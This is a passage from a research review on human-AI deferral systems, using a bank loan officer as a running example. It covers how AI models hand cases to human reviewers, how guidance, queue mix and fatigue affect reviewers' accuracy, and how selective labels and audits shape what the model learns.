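Withholding the prediction leaves the reviewer with little help. Banerjee, Teso and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Guide Human Decision Makers with Vision-Language Models*, object that deferral leaves experts "completely unassisted" on what are often the hardest cases. They also argue that people tend to accept a machine's decision without question. They propose learning to guide, in which the AI describes the relevant features without recommending a decision, and the expert decides every case. This addresses both objections, but experts then spend time on easy cases that a handoff system would have decided for them.

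Their system starts with a model that writes reports on chest X-rays. A second model learns, from a limited number of rated examples, to predict how good a decision each report will lead to. The researchers then train the first model further, rewarding it for reports that the second model predicts will lead to good decisions. A penalty for straying from real reports stops it from producing text that scores well but has little to do with the image.

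In the main comparison, a trained model stood in for the doctor and diagnosed 14 conditions from the image and the report. Its F1 score was 27.4 out of 100 with the new reports and 26.2 with reports from a model trained for just as long without the ratings. The method therefore made the reports slightly more useful to another machine learning model, but a doctor might respond differently, particularly to a fluent report that contains a mistake.

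*Hybrid Decision Making via Conformal VLM-generated Guidance* (Banerjee, Sayin and colleagues, 2026) describes a later system, by some of the same researchers, that gives arguments on both sides. The system first uses a method related to conformal prediction to list the conditions that an X-ray might show. A language model that can read images then writes two or three sentences for and against each condition. The model is instructed to say when one side has little support and to name the most likely alternative explanation. The arguments are meant to keep doctors from simply accepting the list.

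Two general-purpose language models played the doctor. With the arguments, their average F1 scores rose from 47.1 to 50.8 and from 42.3 to 48.9, but both models also missed some serious cases. The list correctly included eight of the nine cases of pneumothorax, or collapsed lung, and both models rejected all eight after reading the arguments.

The simulated doctors could also review only the conditions on the list. It contained about half of the 14 conditions on average and still left out 43% of those that were present. Reducing that to about 9% would have required a list of between 11 and 12 conditions, which would hardly narrow the search. Guidance for a loan officer would have the same weakness if it led her to check only the problems the model had listed.

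*Trustworthy and Practical AI for Healthcare* (Strong, Men and Noble, 2024) tested guidance on real people who received deferred cases. Its language model classifies spinal scan reports by whether each describes a particular disorder. The model defers the cases where its confidence is lowest, and sends each with the best reason for a diagnosis, the best reason against, a conclusion and a probability. In the paper's sample message, the reason for is that the report describes a narrowing that presses on a nerve, the reason against is that the report never names the disorder, and the probability is 60%.

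Twenty biomedical researchers, none of them specialists in spinal disorders, judged the 30 most uncertain cases. Each person answered first and saw the guidance only if their answer differed from the model's. They could then change their answer or keep it. All 20 were more accurate after guidance, and on average they were more accurate than the model. They were more likely to change their answer when the model was right than when it was wrong.

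The model's view helped here, though it hurt in the wildlife experiment. This may be because participants had committed to an answer before they saw it, which may have weakened the anchoring, and because they had the model's written reasons to weigh. But the tasks and the models were different too, and no group in the pilot saw the guidance before answering. With only two possible answers, learning that the model disagreed was enough to reveal its answer. No group learned this without also seeing the written reasons, so the pilot can't show how much the reasons contributed. People also got no guidance when they and the model made the same mistake.

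Reasons may be less useful to specialists. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI advice on x-rays improves interpretation among nonexperts* reports on a study in which physicians read chest X-rays with AI advice that marked the area behind each prediction. Accuracy improved significantly among emergency and internal medicine physicians. Radiologists became more confident, but their accuracy improved only slightly, and the difference was not statistically significant. The physicians received advice rather than deferred cases, but the result still gives a bank reason to check whether guidance makes experienced officers more accurate or only more confident.

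### Whether to give a confidence figure

A confidence figure can indicate how hard a case is without revealing the model's answer. A loan officer who reads "the model was 62% sure" can't tell whether the model leaned towards approval, but could if the note read "the applicant has a 62% chance of repaying". Bondi and colleagues tested only a yes-or-no notice and suggest that more detail about the model's uncertainty might help. They also cite work by Bhatt and colleagues that found people don't always interpret such estimates reliably.

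The figure also has to be accurate, and the probability a language model writes may not be. Strong and colleagues compared their model's written probability with an estimate from a small classifier that read the model's internal state. On average, the written probability differed from the actual frequency by 27 percentage points, and the classifier's estimate differed by 1 point. The system used the classifier's estimate to choose which cases to defer, but the sample message shows the written probability.

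An average over all cases can hide large errors on the deferred ones. Suppose a model's confidence is off by 1 point on the 95% of files that are easy and by 30 points on the other 5%. The average error is only about 2.5 points, but the officer sees only the files where the confidence is off by 30. Strong and colleagues had this problem because about 95% of their labels were negative, so they propose a measure that gives more weight to confidence levels with few cases. On that measure, the errors were 23 points for the written probability and 8 for the classifier. A bank can check more simply by comparing confidence with outcomes on the deferred files alone.

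### How to prepare reviewers

The message sent with each case has to be short, so it may be better to teach reviewers some of what they need to know about the model in advance. In *Teaching Humans When To Defer to a Classifier via Exemplars*, Mozannar, Satyanarayan and Sontag (2021) use a few chosen examples to teach people where an AI is reliable. They assume that someone facing a new case recalls similar examples and does what would have worked on them. A good teaching set therefore covers the kinds of case where people would otherwise rely on the AI too much or too little.

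An algorithm builds the set one example at a time, each time adding the one expected to prevent the most errors. It also chooses how widely each lesson should apply. If people never extend a lesson to cases where it would be wrong, the set achieves at least 63% of the error reduction of the best set of the same size.

A lesson has four steps. A bank's loan officer, for example, might first decide an old application from a self-employed builder. She then sees whether he repaid, what the model predicted and whether she should have relied on it. Next she sees two files near the boundary of the lesson, one where the lesson applies and one where it doesn't, and the features that such files share. Finally, she writes a rule in her own words, such as "the model overestimates seasonal income", which she can consult later.

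Mozannar and colleagues tested the method on 150 online workers who answered questions about passages from Wikipedia. For each question, workers could give their own answer or press a button to let a simulated AI answer. The AI was always right on some topics, such as music or soccer, and always wrong on others. One group of 50 had nine lessons chosen by the new method, another had lessons based on examples chosen by an older method, and the third had no lessons but could see the AI's answer before choosing whether to use it. The scores, out of 100, measure how closely the words of an answer match those of the correct one.

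| | New lessons | Older lessons | No lessons, AI's answer visible |
|---|---|---|---|
| All questions | 58.2 | 52.9 | 57.6 |
| Questions the worker answered | 67.6 | 56.9 | 57.6 |
| Questions left to the AI | 50.7 | 48.1 | 57.8 |

The new lessons helped people recognise questions they should answer themselves, but not questions they could safely leave to the AI. Overall, the group with these lessons did about as well as the group that could see the AI's answers. The second group had an advantage on the questions it left to the AI, because its members could hand over a question when they already agreed with the AI's answer.

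Only 25 of the 50 people given the new lessons worked out the right rules, compared with 14 of the 50 given the older ones. Among people given the new lessons, those who worked out the rules scored 62.8 and the rest scored 53.5. The lessons may not have caused all of this difference, because people who study examples carefully may also answer questions carefully. Even people who wrote accurate rules often failed to follow them.

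Simulated learners did much better. In a test on small photographs, four examples raised accuracy from 91.0% to 96.3%, close to the maximum of 97.9%. But these learners followed the assumed model of human memory perfectly, which the online workers did not.

The rules would be less clear and harder to learn at a bank than in the study, because no loan model is always right about one kind of applicant and always wrong about another. The workers in the study also chose when to use the AI, whereas the officer receives files on which the model has already deferred. If she learns from ordinary files that the model is good with salaried applicants, she may trust it too much on the few it was unsure about. The teaching examples should therefore come from deferred files.

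The best form of support may also differ between officers. *Learning Personalized Decision Support Policies* introduces Modiste, a tool that learns which form of support leads each person to make the fewest errors, and tests it in simulations and with human participants. Such a tool needs either large differences in how well the forms of support work or many decisions to learn from. A bank would need roughly 3,000 decisions from a single officer with each message to detect an effect of 3.5 points, like that of the deferral notice.

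### A specimen message

The bank's third applicant had a 62% chance of repaying, so the model leaned towards approval but deferred. A message for this file could have two parts. The officer sees the first when she opens the file:

> The model has not decided this application. Please decide it yourself and record your decision.

If she approves the loan, she sees nothing more. If she refuses it, the second part appears:

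> The model leaned towards approval. The main reason to approve is that the applicant has missed no payments in four years, and the main reason to refuse is that their debts have doubled since last year. When officers and the model disagreed on deferred applications, the officer was right 73% of the time. You can keep your decision or change it.

The 73% figure comes from the earlier example. Officer A is right and the model wrong on 32% of doubtful applications, and the model is right and she is wrong on 12%, so she is right in 32 of every 44 disagreements. The evidence is stronger for some parts of the message than for others.

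| Element | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Notice that the model has not decided | Accuracy rose by 3.5 points in the experiment by Bondi and colleagues, but the effect may be smaller if the officer receives only deferred files |
| No tentative answer at first | Predictions lowered accuracy in the same experiment, where the model was right on half of the images |
| Model's view after a first decision | All 20 people improved in the pilot by Strong and colleagues, which had no comparison group |
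| One reason on each side | Part of the same pilot, which did not test the reasons separately |
| Record of past disagreements | Untested in these studies |
| No confidence figure | Untested in these studies |

The second part is riskier. For every 12 cases where only the model is right, there are 32 where only officer A is right, so the second part helps only if she changes a wrong decision at least 2.7 times as readily as a right one. Participants in Strong and colleagues' study distinguished good advice from bad, but those in the wildlife experiment hardly did. So the bank should start with the first part alone and add the second only if a trial shows that its officers are selective enough.

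An escalation from an agent needs a different message, because the task is unfinished. If an agent finds two employer names on an applicant's payslips, it should tell the officer what it has already checked and what it will do after each possible answer. None of these experiments tested such a message. The agent should probably ask a specific question, such as "Are these two names the same employer?", since Zhou found that people often left out the fact that would have corrected an agent's plan. If the agent only asks "Should I go on?", the officer has to work out what it needs to know.

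## How a stream of handed-over cases changes the reviewer's judgement

A loan officer may decide thousands of deferred files in a year, and each can affect how she judges the next. The mix of files in her queue shapes what she expects to see, long sessions tire her, and she may lose skills she no longer practises. All of these can change h, the reviewer's accuracy, which the threshold rule treats as fixed.

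### How deferral skews the mix

A model tends to be less confident about classes it has seen few examples of, so it defers those cases more often. Pesenti and colleagues measured this in pneumothorax detection on chest X-rays, where only 3.21% of the training images showed the condition. When the model decided 90% of all cases and deferred the rest, a plain threshold on the classifier's confidence deferred 48.3% of the pneumothorax cases. A method that compares the classifier's confidence with an estimate of the person's confidence deferred 46%, and a system trained with the realizable-consistent loss of Mozannar and colleagues deferred 38.1%.

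Pneumothorax was probably still a small part of the deferred set, though deferral made the mix more even in this case. If it was as common in the test images as in the training images, it made up roughly 12% to 16% of what a reviewer would receive, compared with 3% of all images.

A class can dominate the deferred set if it is rare in the training data but common among new cases. Pesenti and colleagues created this situation by removing training examples of one class from three other datasets. On photographs of galaxies, that class's share of the deferred set rose from just over half to about 90% with two of the methods, and from 46% to 67% with the third, the comparison of confidences. On offensive tweets, it rose from about half to at least 89% with all three methods. A bank might see something similar if it trained its model in good years, when few borrowers defaulted, and then used it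 in a recession.

### How an uneven mix affects accuracy

To find out how people respond to such a queue, the researchers asked online participants to sort galaxies into smooth and non-smooth. Smooth galaxies fade gradually in all directions, while non-smooth ones have visible structure, such as spiral arms. Each of the 226 people in the analysis judged 150 images and knew that an AI had deferred them. One group saw 75 of each kind, another saw 135 smooth and 15 non-smooth, and the third saw 15 smooth and 135 non-smooth. The instructions didn't mention these proportions, and nobody found out whether their answers were right.

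| Share of smooth images | Accuracy on smooth | Accuracy on non-smooth | Accuracy on all images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 62% | 86% | 65% |
| 50% | 72% | about 78% | 75% |
| 10% | 79% | about 65% | 66% |

The two approximate figures are calculated from the group averages. People did worst on whichever class made up most of their queue. If the two uneven groups had been as accurate on each class as the balanced group, they would have classified about 73% and 77% of all images correctly. The uneven mix therefore lowered their accuracy by about 8 and 11 percentage points. In a system that defers one case in ten, a drop of that size would lower joint accuracy by about one point.

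The researchers recruited 300 people and excluded the 74 who left the browser tab more than once. Five of the six differences between groups are statistically significant with this exclusion, with everyone who left even once excluded, and with no one excluded. The exception is the gain on smooth galaxies when they were rare, from 72% to 79%, which is significant only with no one excluded. The evidence is therefore stronger for a loss on the common class than for a gain on the rare one.

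Accuracy didn't change significantly between the first, second and third sets of 50 images. This makes tiredness an unlikely cause and suggests that the mix affected people early on.

### Why people did worse on the common class

In the prevalence effect, the best-known effect of an uneven mix, people miss targets more often when targets are rare, as weapons are in airport luggage. If the galaxy participants had behaved this way, they would have made more errors on the rare class, the opposite of what happened. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications on visual search. When targets were rare, people needed more evidence before they reported one. The shift was about 1.8 standard deviations, though smaller studies found larger shifts, so the true figure may be lower. People's ability to tell targets from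 other objects didn't change reliably.

Pesenti and colleagues think the test-taker's effect is a better explanation. Students who have marked "A" several times in a row on a multiple-choice exam may switch to "B" because they expect the right answers to look random. Similarly, a participant who expects about equal numbers of both types of galaxy will choose the rare one too often. The accuracy figures fit this account, since answers in both unbalanced groups moved towards an even split. When 90% of the images were smooth, people answered "smooth" about 57% of the time, compared with 67% if they had been as accurate on each class as the balanced group. When 10% were smooth, they answered "smooth" about 39% of the time instead of 27%.

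The researchers also looked at trials where people switched from one answer to the other. In the uneven groups, a switch was less likely to be right after a longer run of identical answers, while the balanced group showed no such decline. They consider this analysis exploratory rather than conclusive.

The same pattern would appear even if runs had no effect on people. In the group with mostly smooth galaxies, "smooth" answers were right about 98% of the time and "non-smooth" answers only about 20%, because so few images were non-smooth. Longer runs were more likely to be runs of "smooth", and so to end with a switch to "non-smooth", which was usually wrong. If every answer had been independent of the previous ones, switches would have been right 64% of the time after a single answer and 43% after a run of five. The analysis therefore can't show that long runs made people doubt their judgement.

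Another explanation is prevalence-induced concept change, in which people widen their idea of a category as it becomes rare. *When experience does not promote expertise* describes an experiment with dots that ranged from blue to purple. When blue dots became rare, participants were more likely to label purple dots blue. Caruso and colleagues cite categorisation experiments by Lyu and colleagues in which people widened the rare category when they received no feedback but narrowed it when they did. The galaxy participants received no feedback, so they may have come to see more galaxies as belonging to the rare class.

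Both explanations predict the main result. Telling participants the true mix could help distinguish the two explanations, because it would correct a false expectation but might not undo a change in what people count as smooth.

Feedback seems to matter with medical images too. In *How one block of trials influences the next*, a large online study of skin lesions, people who received feedback became more reluctant to report a rare class. People without feedback shifted slightly the other way, but the change was not statistically significant. Expertise may do little to prevent the effect of feedback. *Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells* tested novices and experts on telling cancerous cells from normal ones. According to Caruso and colleagues, feedback made both groups more reluctant to report rare cancerous cells, and neither group shifted significantly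 without it.

A bank's staff could therefore err in either direction. A loan officer may wait years to learn whether a borrower repays, and she never learns whether the applicants she refused would have repaid. Her situation is closer to that of the galaxy participants, who chose the rare class too often. A fraud analyst who can phone the customer and learn the truth within a day is more likely to miss rare cases.

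### Delegation that helps, and queues of hard cases

People can also do better on the cases an AI hands them. Hemmer and colleagues (2023) compared people working on cases delegated by an AI with people working on randomly chosen cases. According to Pesenti and colleagues, those with delegated cases were more satisfied with the task and more confident in their ability to do it (self-efficacy). *Adaptive Human-Agent Teaming* (2025), a review of research on human-AI teamwork, adds that performance and satisfaction improved whether or not people knew that an AI was delegating.

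This doesn't contradict the galaxy study, because Hemmer and colleagues varied whether people received delegated cases, while Pesenti and colleagues gave everyone deferred images and varied only the mix. A rejector can choose each case sensibly and still produce a queue that lowers the reviewer's accuracy. Performance may also have improved without any improvement in the participants' judgement, because a good rejector picks cases that suit people.

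Some deferred cases are hard for everyone, as the wildlife images were. An officer who sees only hard files will probably take longer over each one. If the average review costs £40 instead of £20, the threshold for deferring to an officer who is right 90% of the time falls from 85% to 80%. She also no longer sees the clear files that could remind her what a typical good or bad application looks like. The galaxy study can't show whether losing them matters, because nobody in it saw easy images that the model had kept. A direct test would give two groups the same hard files and mix easy ones into one group's queue.

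Habits from one queue can also carry over to another. In the skin-lesion study, people who had just finished a set with few targets and regular feedback were more reluctant to report targets in the next set. An officer who reviews deferred files in the morning might apply the same standard to ordinary applications in the afternoon.

### Fatigue

The galaxy task took about 10 minutes, so it provides little evidence of what happens over a working day. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues, 2026) cites an incident in which a radiologist made a critical misdiagnosis after reading 162 cases in a day, when the typical load was 50. This one incident can't show that the workload caused the error.

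Zhang and colleagues built fatigue into the deferral policy. They assume that a reviewer's accuracy rises over the first few cases and then falls along an S-shaped curve towards a minimum. In one of their examples, applied to a session of 100 cases, the reviewer starts at 90%, reaches nearly 100% after 5 cases, drops to 85% after about 38, and ends near 70%. With the bank's costs, the threshold would fall from about 95% at the peak to 80% after about 38 cases and 65% by the end, so the system should hand over fewer files as the session goes on.

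Each handoff makes the reviewer more tired for later cases, so adjusting the threshold to her current accuracy isn't enough. It may be better for the system to decide a moderately hard case itself if a harder one is likely later. Zhang and colleagues therefore used reinforcement learning to train a policy that considers both the current case and the number of cases the reviewer has already decided, and that must stay within a budget for human work.

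On four image datasets, the policy was generally more accurate than four existing methods at every level of coverage. But the reviewers were all simulated, and their errors depended on how many cases they had decided, not on how hard each case was. The results show that the method works if people tire in the assumed way, but the experiments didn't test whether they do. The simulation also allowed no recovery within a session, so it can't show how much a break would help.

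### Routine approval and loss of skill

When an agent asks for approval at every step, nearly every request is fine. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that people reviewing these requests develop approval fatigue and stop paying close attention to what they approve. The article is a position paper with no new data. It cites programmers' own accounts of how dull the work is and a study by Dhanorkar and colleagues, in which experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a faithful guide to what the agent would do and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests. The paper gives no figure for how many more errors people let through because of approval fatigue.

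Caruso and colleagues report that in some experiments, making targets rare raised the miss rate from 10% to between 30% and 40%. Suppose an agent asks an officer to approve 1,000 payments, of which 10 are wrong. She lets one wrong payment through at a miss rate of 10%, and four at 40%. The miss rate for payments could be quite different, since the experiments used visual tasks. Experience may not solve the problem, as *When experience does not promote expertise* found that security professionals failed to detect fake identity documents when these were rare.

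The risk is probably greater with fixed triggers than with confidence thresholds. An officer who has to check every payment above £2,000 might find an error in one of every 100. The model's best guess is wrong on 16 of the bank's 40 doubtful loan applications, so the person reviewing them has more reason to stay alert.

Mitchell and colleagues also warn that people lose the skills they need for oversight. They build on what Bainbridge in 1983 called the irony of automation, in which the more a system does, the less practice its operators get and the less prepared they are for the rare cases where they have to step in. The paper cites research that links sustained AI use with weaker critical thinking and a reduced ability to recognise abnormalities. It also cites initial evidence of lower brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model, though this is not a direct measure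 of how well they would review a case.

One objection is that people will adapt, as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that users of a search engine only have to judge its results, whereas users of an agent have to authorise its actions while keeping track of a long plan. This difference is a good reason to expect slower adaptation, but it doesn't show that people will fail to adapt.

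Deferral may affect skill differently from approval. An officer who receives deferred files still makes complete decisions on the hardest cases, but she loses practice on the clear ones, and a new officer may never learn what an ordinary application looks like. The research that Mitchell and colleagues describe is mainly about people who use AI to help with their own work, so it is weak evidence about someone who decides alone on the cases an AI leaves to her.

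### Recalculating the threshold

Suppose the bank's records show that an officer was right on 90% of doubtful files when she decided every application. With the bank's usual cost ratio of 1 to 20, the threshold is 85%. Once the system is running, she sees only deferred files and her accuracy on them falls to 80%, so the threshold should now be 75%.

A system tuned on the old records would keep handing over files on which the model is between 75% and 85% accurate. At 80%, the expected cost of errors is £80 whether the model or the officer decides, but sending the file to the officer adds £20 for the review.

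Lowering the threshold shortens the queue, which may change the officer's accuracy again. Suppose she receives 30 files a day at a threshold of 85% and is right on 80% of them. Lowering the threshold by one percentage point removes one file from her daily queue, which raises her accuracy by half a percentage point. The table shows the daily cost of the original 30 files, including those the model now decides.

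| Threshold | Files sent to the officer | Her accuracy | Daily cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 85% | 30 | 80% | £3,000 |
| 78% | 23 | 83.5% | £2,496 |
| 75% | 20 | 85% | £2,400 |
| 73% | 18 | 86% | £2,376 |

A threshold of 78% is about 5 points below her accuracy, as the basic rule requires. But the cost is lowest at a threshold of about 73%, because the basic rule leaves out the effect of each file on the others. When she has 18 files, one more lowers her accuracy on all of them by half a point, which costs 18 × 0.5% × £400, or £36. This brings the full cost of a review to £56.

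If deferral makes the officer more accurate instead, the threshold should rise. Either way, the bank needs to measure her accuracy on the files she now receives, at her current workload.

### Remedies

Each proposed remedy addresses a particular effect, and few have had a direct test.

| Effect | Proposed remedy | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Errors on the common class | Tell reviewers that the mix may be uneven, or design the rejector to allow for it | Untested suggestions by Pesenti and colleagues |
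| Missed rare cases | Short bursts of work with many targets and feedback | Worked in search experiments that Caruso and colleagues review |
| Fatigue | Hand over fewer cases as the reviewer tires | Tested by Zhang and colleagues in simulation only |
| Fatigue | Breaks, rotation and shifts | Proposed by Mitchell and colleagues, who did not test them |
| Routine approval | Group related actions for review, automate simple checks, and plant known errors | Proposed by Mitchell and colleagues, who did not test them |
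| Loss of skill | Regular work without AI | Proposed by Mitchell and colleagues, who did not test it |

Telling officers about the mix takes little effort, but it could cause the opposite error. An officer who reads that 90% of deferred applicants repay may start to approve files without much thought. Adding cases to balance the queue adds a lot of work. An officer with 135 files of one class and 15 of the other would need 120 more of the smaller class, which means 80% more reviews.

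The evidence is strongest for bursts, which are short sets of cases with frequent targets and feedback. Wolfe and colleagues inserted them between longer sets with rare targets and no feedback. People became more willing to report targets, and remained so during the longer sets. *When experience does not promote expertise* points out that feedback on every live decision is impossible, because nobody would need a human screener if the right answer were already known. A bank could avoid this problem by using old files with known outcomes for the bursts.

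However, bursts would be the wrong remedy for officers who already choose the rare class too often, as the galaxy participants did. Ordinary feedback on a queue with few targets can also make people miss more of them. The bank should therefore find out which error its officers make before choosing a remedy.

Planted errors can help with this because they show directly whether a reviewer catches a known mistake, but they provide information slowly. If an officer misses 4 of 20 planted errors, her estimated miss rate is 20%, with a 95% interval from about 6% to 44%. Mitchell and colleagues also suggest tracking whether review times fall while approval rates stay the same. They acknowledge that such monitoring is workplace surveillance, that employers could use the data to judge performance, and that a measure may become less reliable once it is a target. Reviewers may resist other remedies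 too. The paper cites initial evidence that people like systems less when the design reduces over-reliance.

The bank can estimate the cost of regular practice. Suppose it sends officer A 3 of the 60 clear applications in every 100 and hides the model's answer. She is right on 90% of these applications and the model on 95%, so each one costs £20 for the review and another £20 in expected errors. The total is £120, which adds about 2% to the £5,200 that the bank already spends on errors and reviews for every 100 applications.

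## What the AI learns from the cases it hands over

A handoff rule determines which files reach an officer, and therefore which human answers the bank has when it next trains the model. A bank that defers one file in ten gets no human answers for the other nine. The model was most confident about those nine, so the bank learns least about the errors the model makes with high confidence.

### Errors that nobody sees

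Researchers use the term "selective labels problem" for situations where the right answer to a case becomes known only if someone made a particular decision about it. *Optimal Policies for the Homogeneous Selective Labels Problem* (2020) gives the example of bail. A court can find out whether a defendant it releases commits another offence before trial, but not whether a defendant it keeps in jail would have done so.

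Medicine has an older name for a closely related problem, verification bias. Estimates of a test's accuracy can be wrong if only selected patients get the definitive test. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) cites Corbin and colleagues, who found that evaluating a model only on patients with known outcomes can substantially misstate its performance on everyone else. Treatment can also hide outcomes. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026) studies patients after cardiac arrest. If doctors withdraw life support, nobody learns whether the patient would have recovered.

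When a bank's AI defers some loan applications to an officer, the bank sees the officer's decision only on those applications, and it sees repayment only on the loans it makes. In content moderation, the right answer is a person's judgement, so a mistake in a case the AI decides itself may go unnoticed unless a user complains.

Suppose a system receives 10,000 cases, decides 9,000 of them (90% coverage) and hands the other 1,000 to reviewers. If it is wrong on 4% of the cases it decides, it makes 360 errors that nobody sees. If its best guess is right on 60% of the reviewed cases, it would be right on 92.4% of all 10,000. The reviewed cases therefore give a poor estimate of the system's overall accuracy and no information about the 360 errors.

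Retraining on the deferred set alone can make the model worse. Suppose 2,000 of the applicants are salaried, and 3% will default. The system defers 100 of their files, mostly unusual ones, and 40 of those applicants default. A simple model retrained on only these files, if it can't detect what made them unusual, will predict a 40% default rate for all salaried applicants.

How far the bank can correct for this depends on what influenced the selection. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) explains that analysts can adjust for selection if they have every feature that influenced it, but not if people also used unrecorded information. A rejector uses only recorded features, so its selection is easier to correct for than an officer's. But no adjustment can supply answers for a kind of file the system never defers.

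### Random audits

A random audit fills this gap by giving every automated case some chance of review. Auditing 5% of the 9,000 automated cases would cover 450 cases and find about 18 errors. The estimated error rate would be 4%, with a 95% interval of roughly 2% to 6%, or about 180 to 540 errors in total. Narrowing the interval to one percentage point either side of the estimate would take about 1,500 reviews.

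The audit partly pays for itself. At £20 a review, 450 reviews cost £9,000. If reviewers make no mistakes and catch all 18 errors before they do any harm, they save £400 an error, or £7,200, so the bank pays a net £1,800 for the information. The clear files that officer A decides for practice could also serve as an audit if the bank chose them at random. She decides three in every 60, or 5%, and the model's answer is already hidden from her.

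Audited files can also correct the training data. Each one represents 20 automated files, so it should count 20 times as much in retraining as a deferred file. With the same weighting, the 18 errors found in the audit give an estimate of 360 errors among all the automated files.

A 5% audit gives only a rough estimate of the error rate in a small group. If 500 of the automated files come from self-employed applicants and 100 of those are wrong, the audit will include about 25 of the files and find about 5 errors. The 95% interval for that group's error rate runs from about 7% to 41%. The bank could audit a larger share of such a group's files and give each audited file from the group a smaller weight.

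The auditor's mistakes also matter when the model's errors are rare. An auditor who is right on 95% of files, whether or not the model is right, would disagree with the model on about 39 of the 450. She would be wrong in about 22 of those disagreements, and the model's error rate would appear to be 8.6% instead of 4%. The bank should therefore have a second person examine the disagreements.

### Answers that copy the AI's

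A reviewer who sees the model's answer first tends to give a similar one, so her answer is no longer independent evidence. On the 40 doubtful files in the earlier example, officer A was right 80% of the time and the model 60%. If their errors are independent, they agree on 56% of these files. If A sees the model's answer and switches to it in half of their disagreements, they agree on 78%.

A bank that treats her answers as correct would conclude that the model is right on 78% of the doubtful files. That is above the 75% threshold for these files, so the system would stop deferring them, even though the model is still right on only 60% of them. The bank would then stop getting human answers that could reveal the mistake.

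Retraining on such answers also reinforces the model's own errors. When officer A works independently, 8 of every 100 answers she gives repeat a mistake by the model, compared with 24 when she switches to the model's answer in half of their disagreements.

The remedy is to record her answer before she sees the model's, and to use only that first answer for training and evaluation. The two-part message described earlier makes this possible. Auditors should also record their answers before seeing the model's. If they see the model's decision first and accept half of the errors they would otherwise have caught, they will find 9 errors instead of 18, and the bank will estimate an error rate of 2%.

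### Choosing which answers to collect

A deferral rule sends a case to a person because her answer is likely to be better than the AI's. The active method of Charusaie and colleagues, described earlier, instead picks the cases whose answers will teach the AI the most about when she makes mistakes.

Suppose an officer is reliable on loans up to a certain size and unreliable above it, and the bank starts with 100 possible cut-offs. Asking her about a loan near the middle of the range rules out about half of them, because the cut-off must be higher if she gets it right and lower if she gets it wrong. Repeating this with the remaining cut-offs would find the right one in about seven questions. The actual algorithm picks at random among the cases for which the remaining cut-offs give different predictions, so it would usually need a few more questions.

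The guarantee holds only if one of the candidate rules predicts the person's errors perfectly and one of the available pairs of classifier and rejector makes no errors. An earlier version of the algorithm asks the person about cases on which the candidate rejectors disagree. It needs no rule for the person's errors, but it can get stuck if more than one pair is perfect. The researchers tested the main method only on artificial data with a single feature, where it needed fewer human answers than joint or staged training to reach a similar error rate.

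### Learning from the outcomes of past decisions

Old files often show what happened after an officer's decision, but not what would have happened after a different one. Machine learning researchers call this bandit feedback, after a gambler who learns only about the slot machine she plays. In *Human-AI Collaboration with Bandit Feedback*, Gao, Saar-Tsechansky and colleagues (2021) train a decision-making algorithm and a router on such records.

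Suppose loan officers offered 100 similar applicants a loan at either 6% or 9% interest. They offered 6% to 80 applicants, and 48 of those loans made a profit. They offered 9% to the other 20, and 14 of those loans did.

1. It estimates how likely the officers were to make each choice, here 80% and 20%.
2. It divides each outcome by the probability of the choice that led to it. Each profitable loan at 9% counts as five, so the estimate for offering everyone 9% is 70 profitable loans.
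3. It compares this with the officers' own result of 62, less the cost of their time, and routes such cases to whichever does better.

The estimate is valid only if the records are free of the hidden confounding described earlier. The method is also unstable when a choice was rare, because a few outcomes receive very large weights. Gao and colleagues capped each weight at 10.

In tests on five datasets, using simulated and real human answers, the combined system did better than either the people or the algorithm alone. The gain tended to shrink as the algorithm became more capable.

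The method has nothing to compare when officers always make the same choice. As *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) points out, a model trained on observed outcomes must extrapolate to such cases and may be wrong. In *Learning Complementary Policies for Human-AI Teams*, Gao, Saar-Tsechansky and colleagues (2023) propose treating consistent choices as a sign of expertise. They also route cases unlike the training data to people. But officers may be unanimous because they share a mistake, and nobody can tell that from expertise using the records.

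### Learning while the system runs

A bank without old files can learn as it goes when to trust its model. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues, 2026) studies a system in which a language model answers each query and gives a confidence level. The system either accepts the answer or sends the query to a queue for experts. It learns whether the model was right only after an expert has reached a deferred query.

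A few early successes can stop the system from learning. Suppose the model is right on 70% of queries at some confidence level, and the system should defer when accuracy is below 75%. The first review has a 70% chance of finding the model right. Measured accuracy would then be 100%, so a system that relies on this figure would never defer at that level again.

The algorithm proposed by Saketos and colleagues uses a cautious lower estimate of the model's accuracy, which starts at zero for every confidence level and rises as reviews accumulate. Over a run of 100,000 queries, the estimate would pass 75% only after 49 reviews, even if every review found the model right. Until then, the system keeps deferring and collecting answers unless the queue is too long.

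The guarantee concerns regret, the extra loss compared with a policy given the true accuracies from the start. If every confidence level is clearly above or below the threshold, regret grows only with the logarithm of the number of queries. In the worst case, it grows roughly with the square root, so 100 times as many queries lead to about 10 times the regret. No algorithm can do much better. The proof assumes that queries arrive independently from an unchanging mix and that the language model doesn't change.

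Saketos and colleagues tested the method on mathematical and medical questions, measuring confidence as the share of 20 generated answers that agreed. This measure was nearly useless on the medical questions. Even when all 20 answers agreed, the two models were right only 79% and 68% of the time, and a policy that treated the agreement rate as accurate had 20 to 65 times the regret of the best learning algorithm. On the mathematical questions, where agreement was informative, that policy did about as well as the main algorithm. Learning from handoffs is therefore most valuable when the model's confidence is misleading.

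*Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (Dang, Montreuil and colleagues, 2026) covers systems whose reviewers come and go and change in accuracy. After each decision, the system learns only whether the answer it used was right. It therefore occasionally picks an option at random, to check options it might otherwise not use. If it does this 5% of the time and has four options (approve, refuse, officer A or officer B), each option has at least a 1.25% chance of being chosen on every file.

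The upper limit on this method's regret grows with the number of cases to the power of two-thirds, so 1,000 times as many cases raise the limit 100-fold. Under a further condition on the model's scores, the limit grows with the square root of the number of cases. The proof covers linear models and requires that the same case always has the same probability of each outcome. The method also requires feedback on whether automated decisions were right, which a bank can't get for the loans it refuses.

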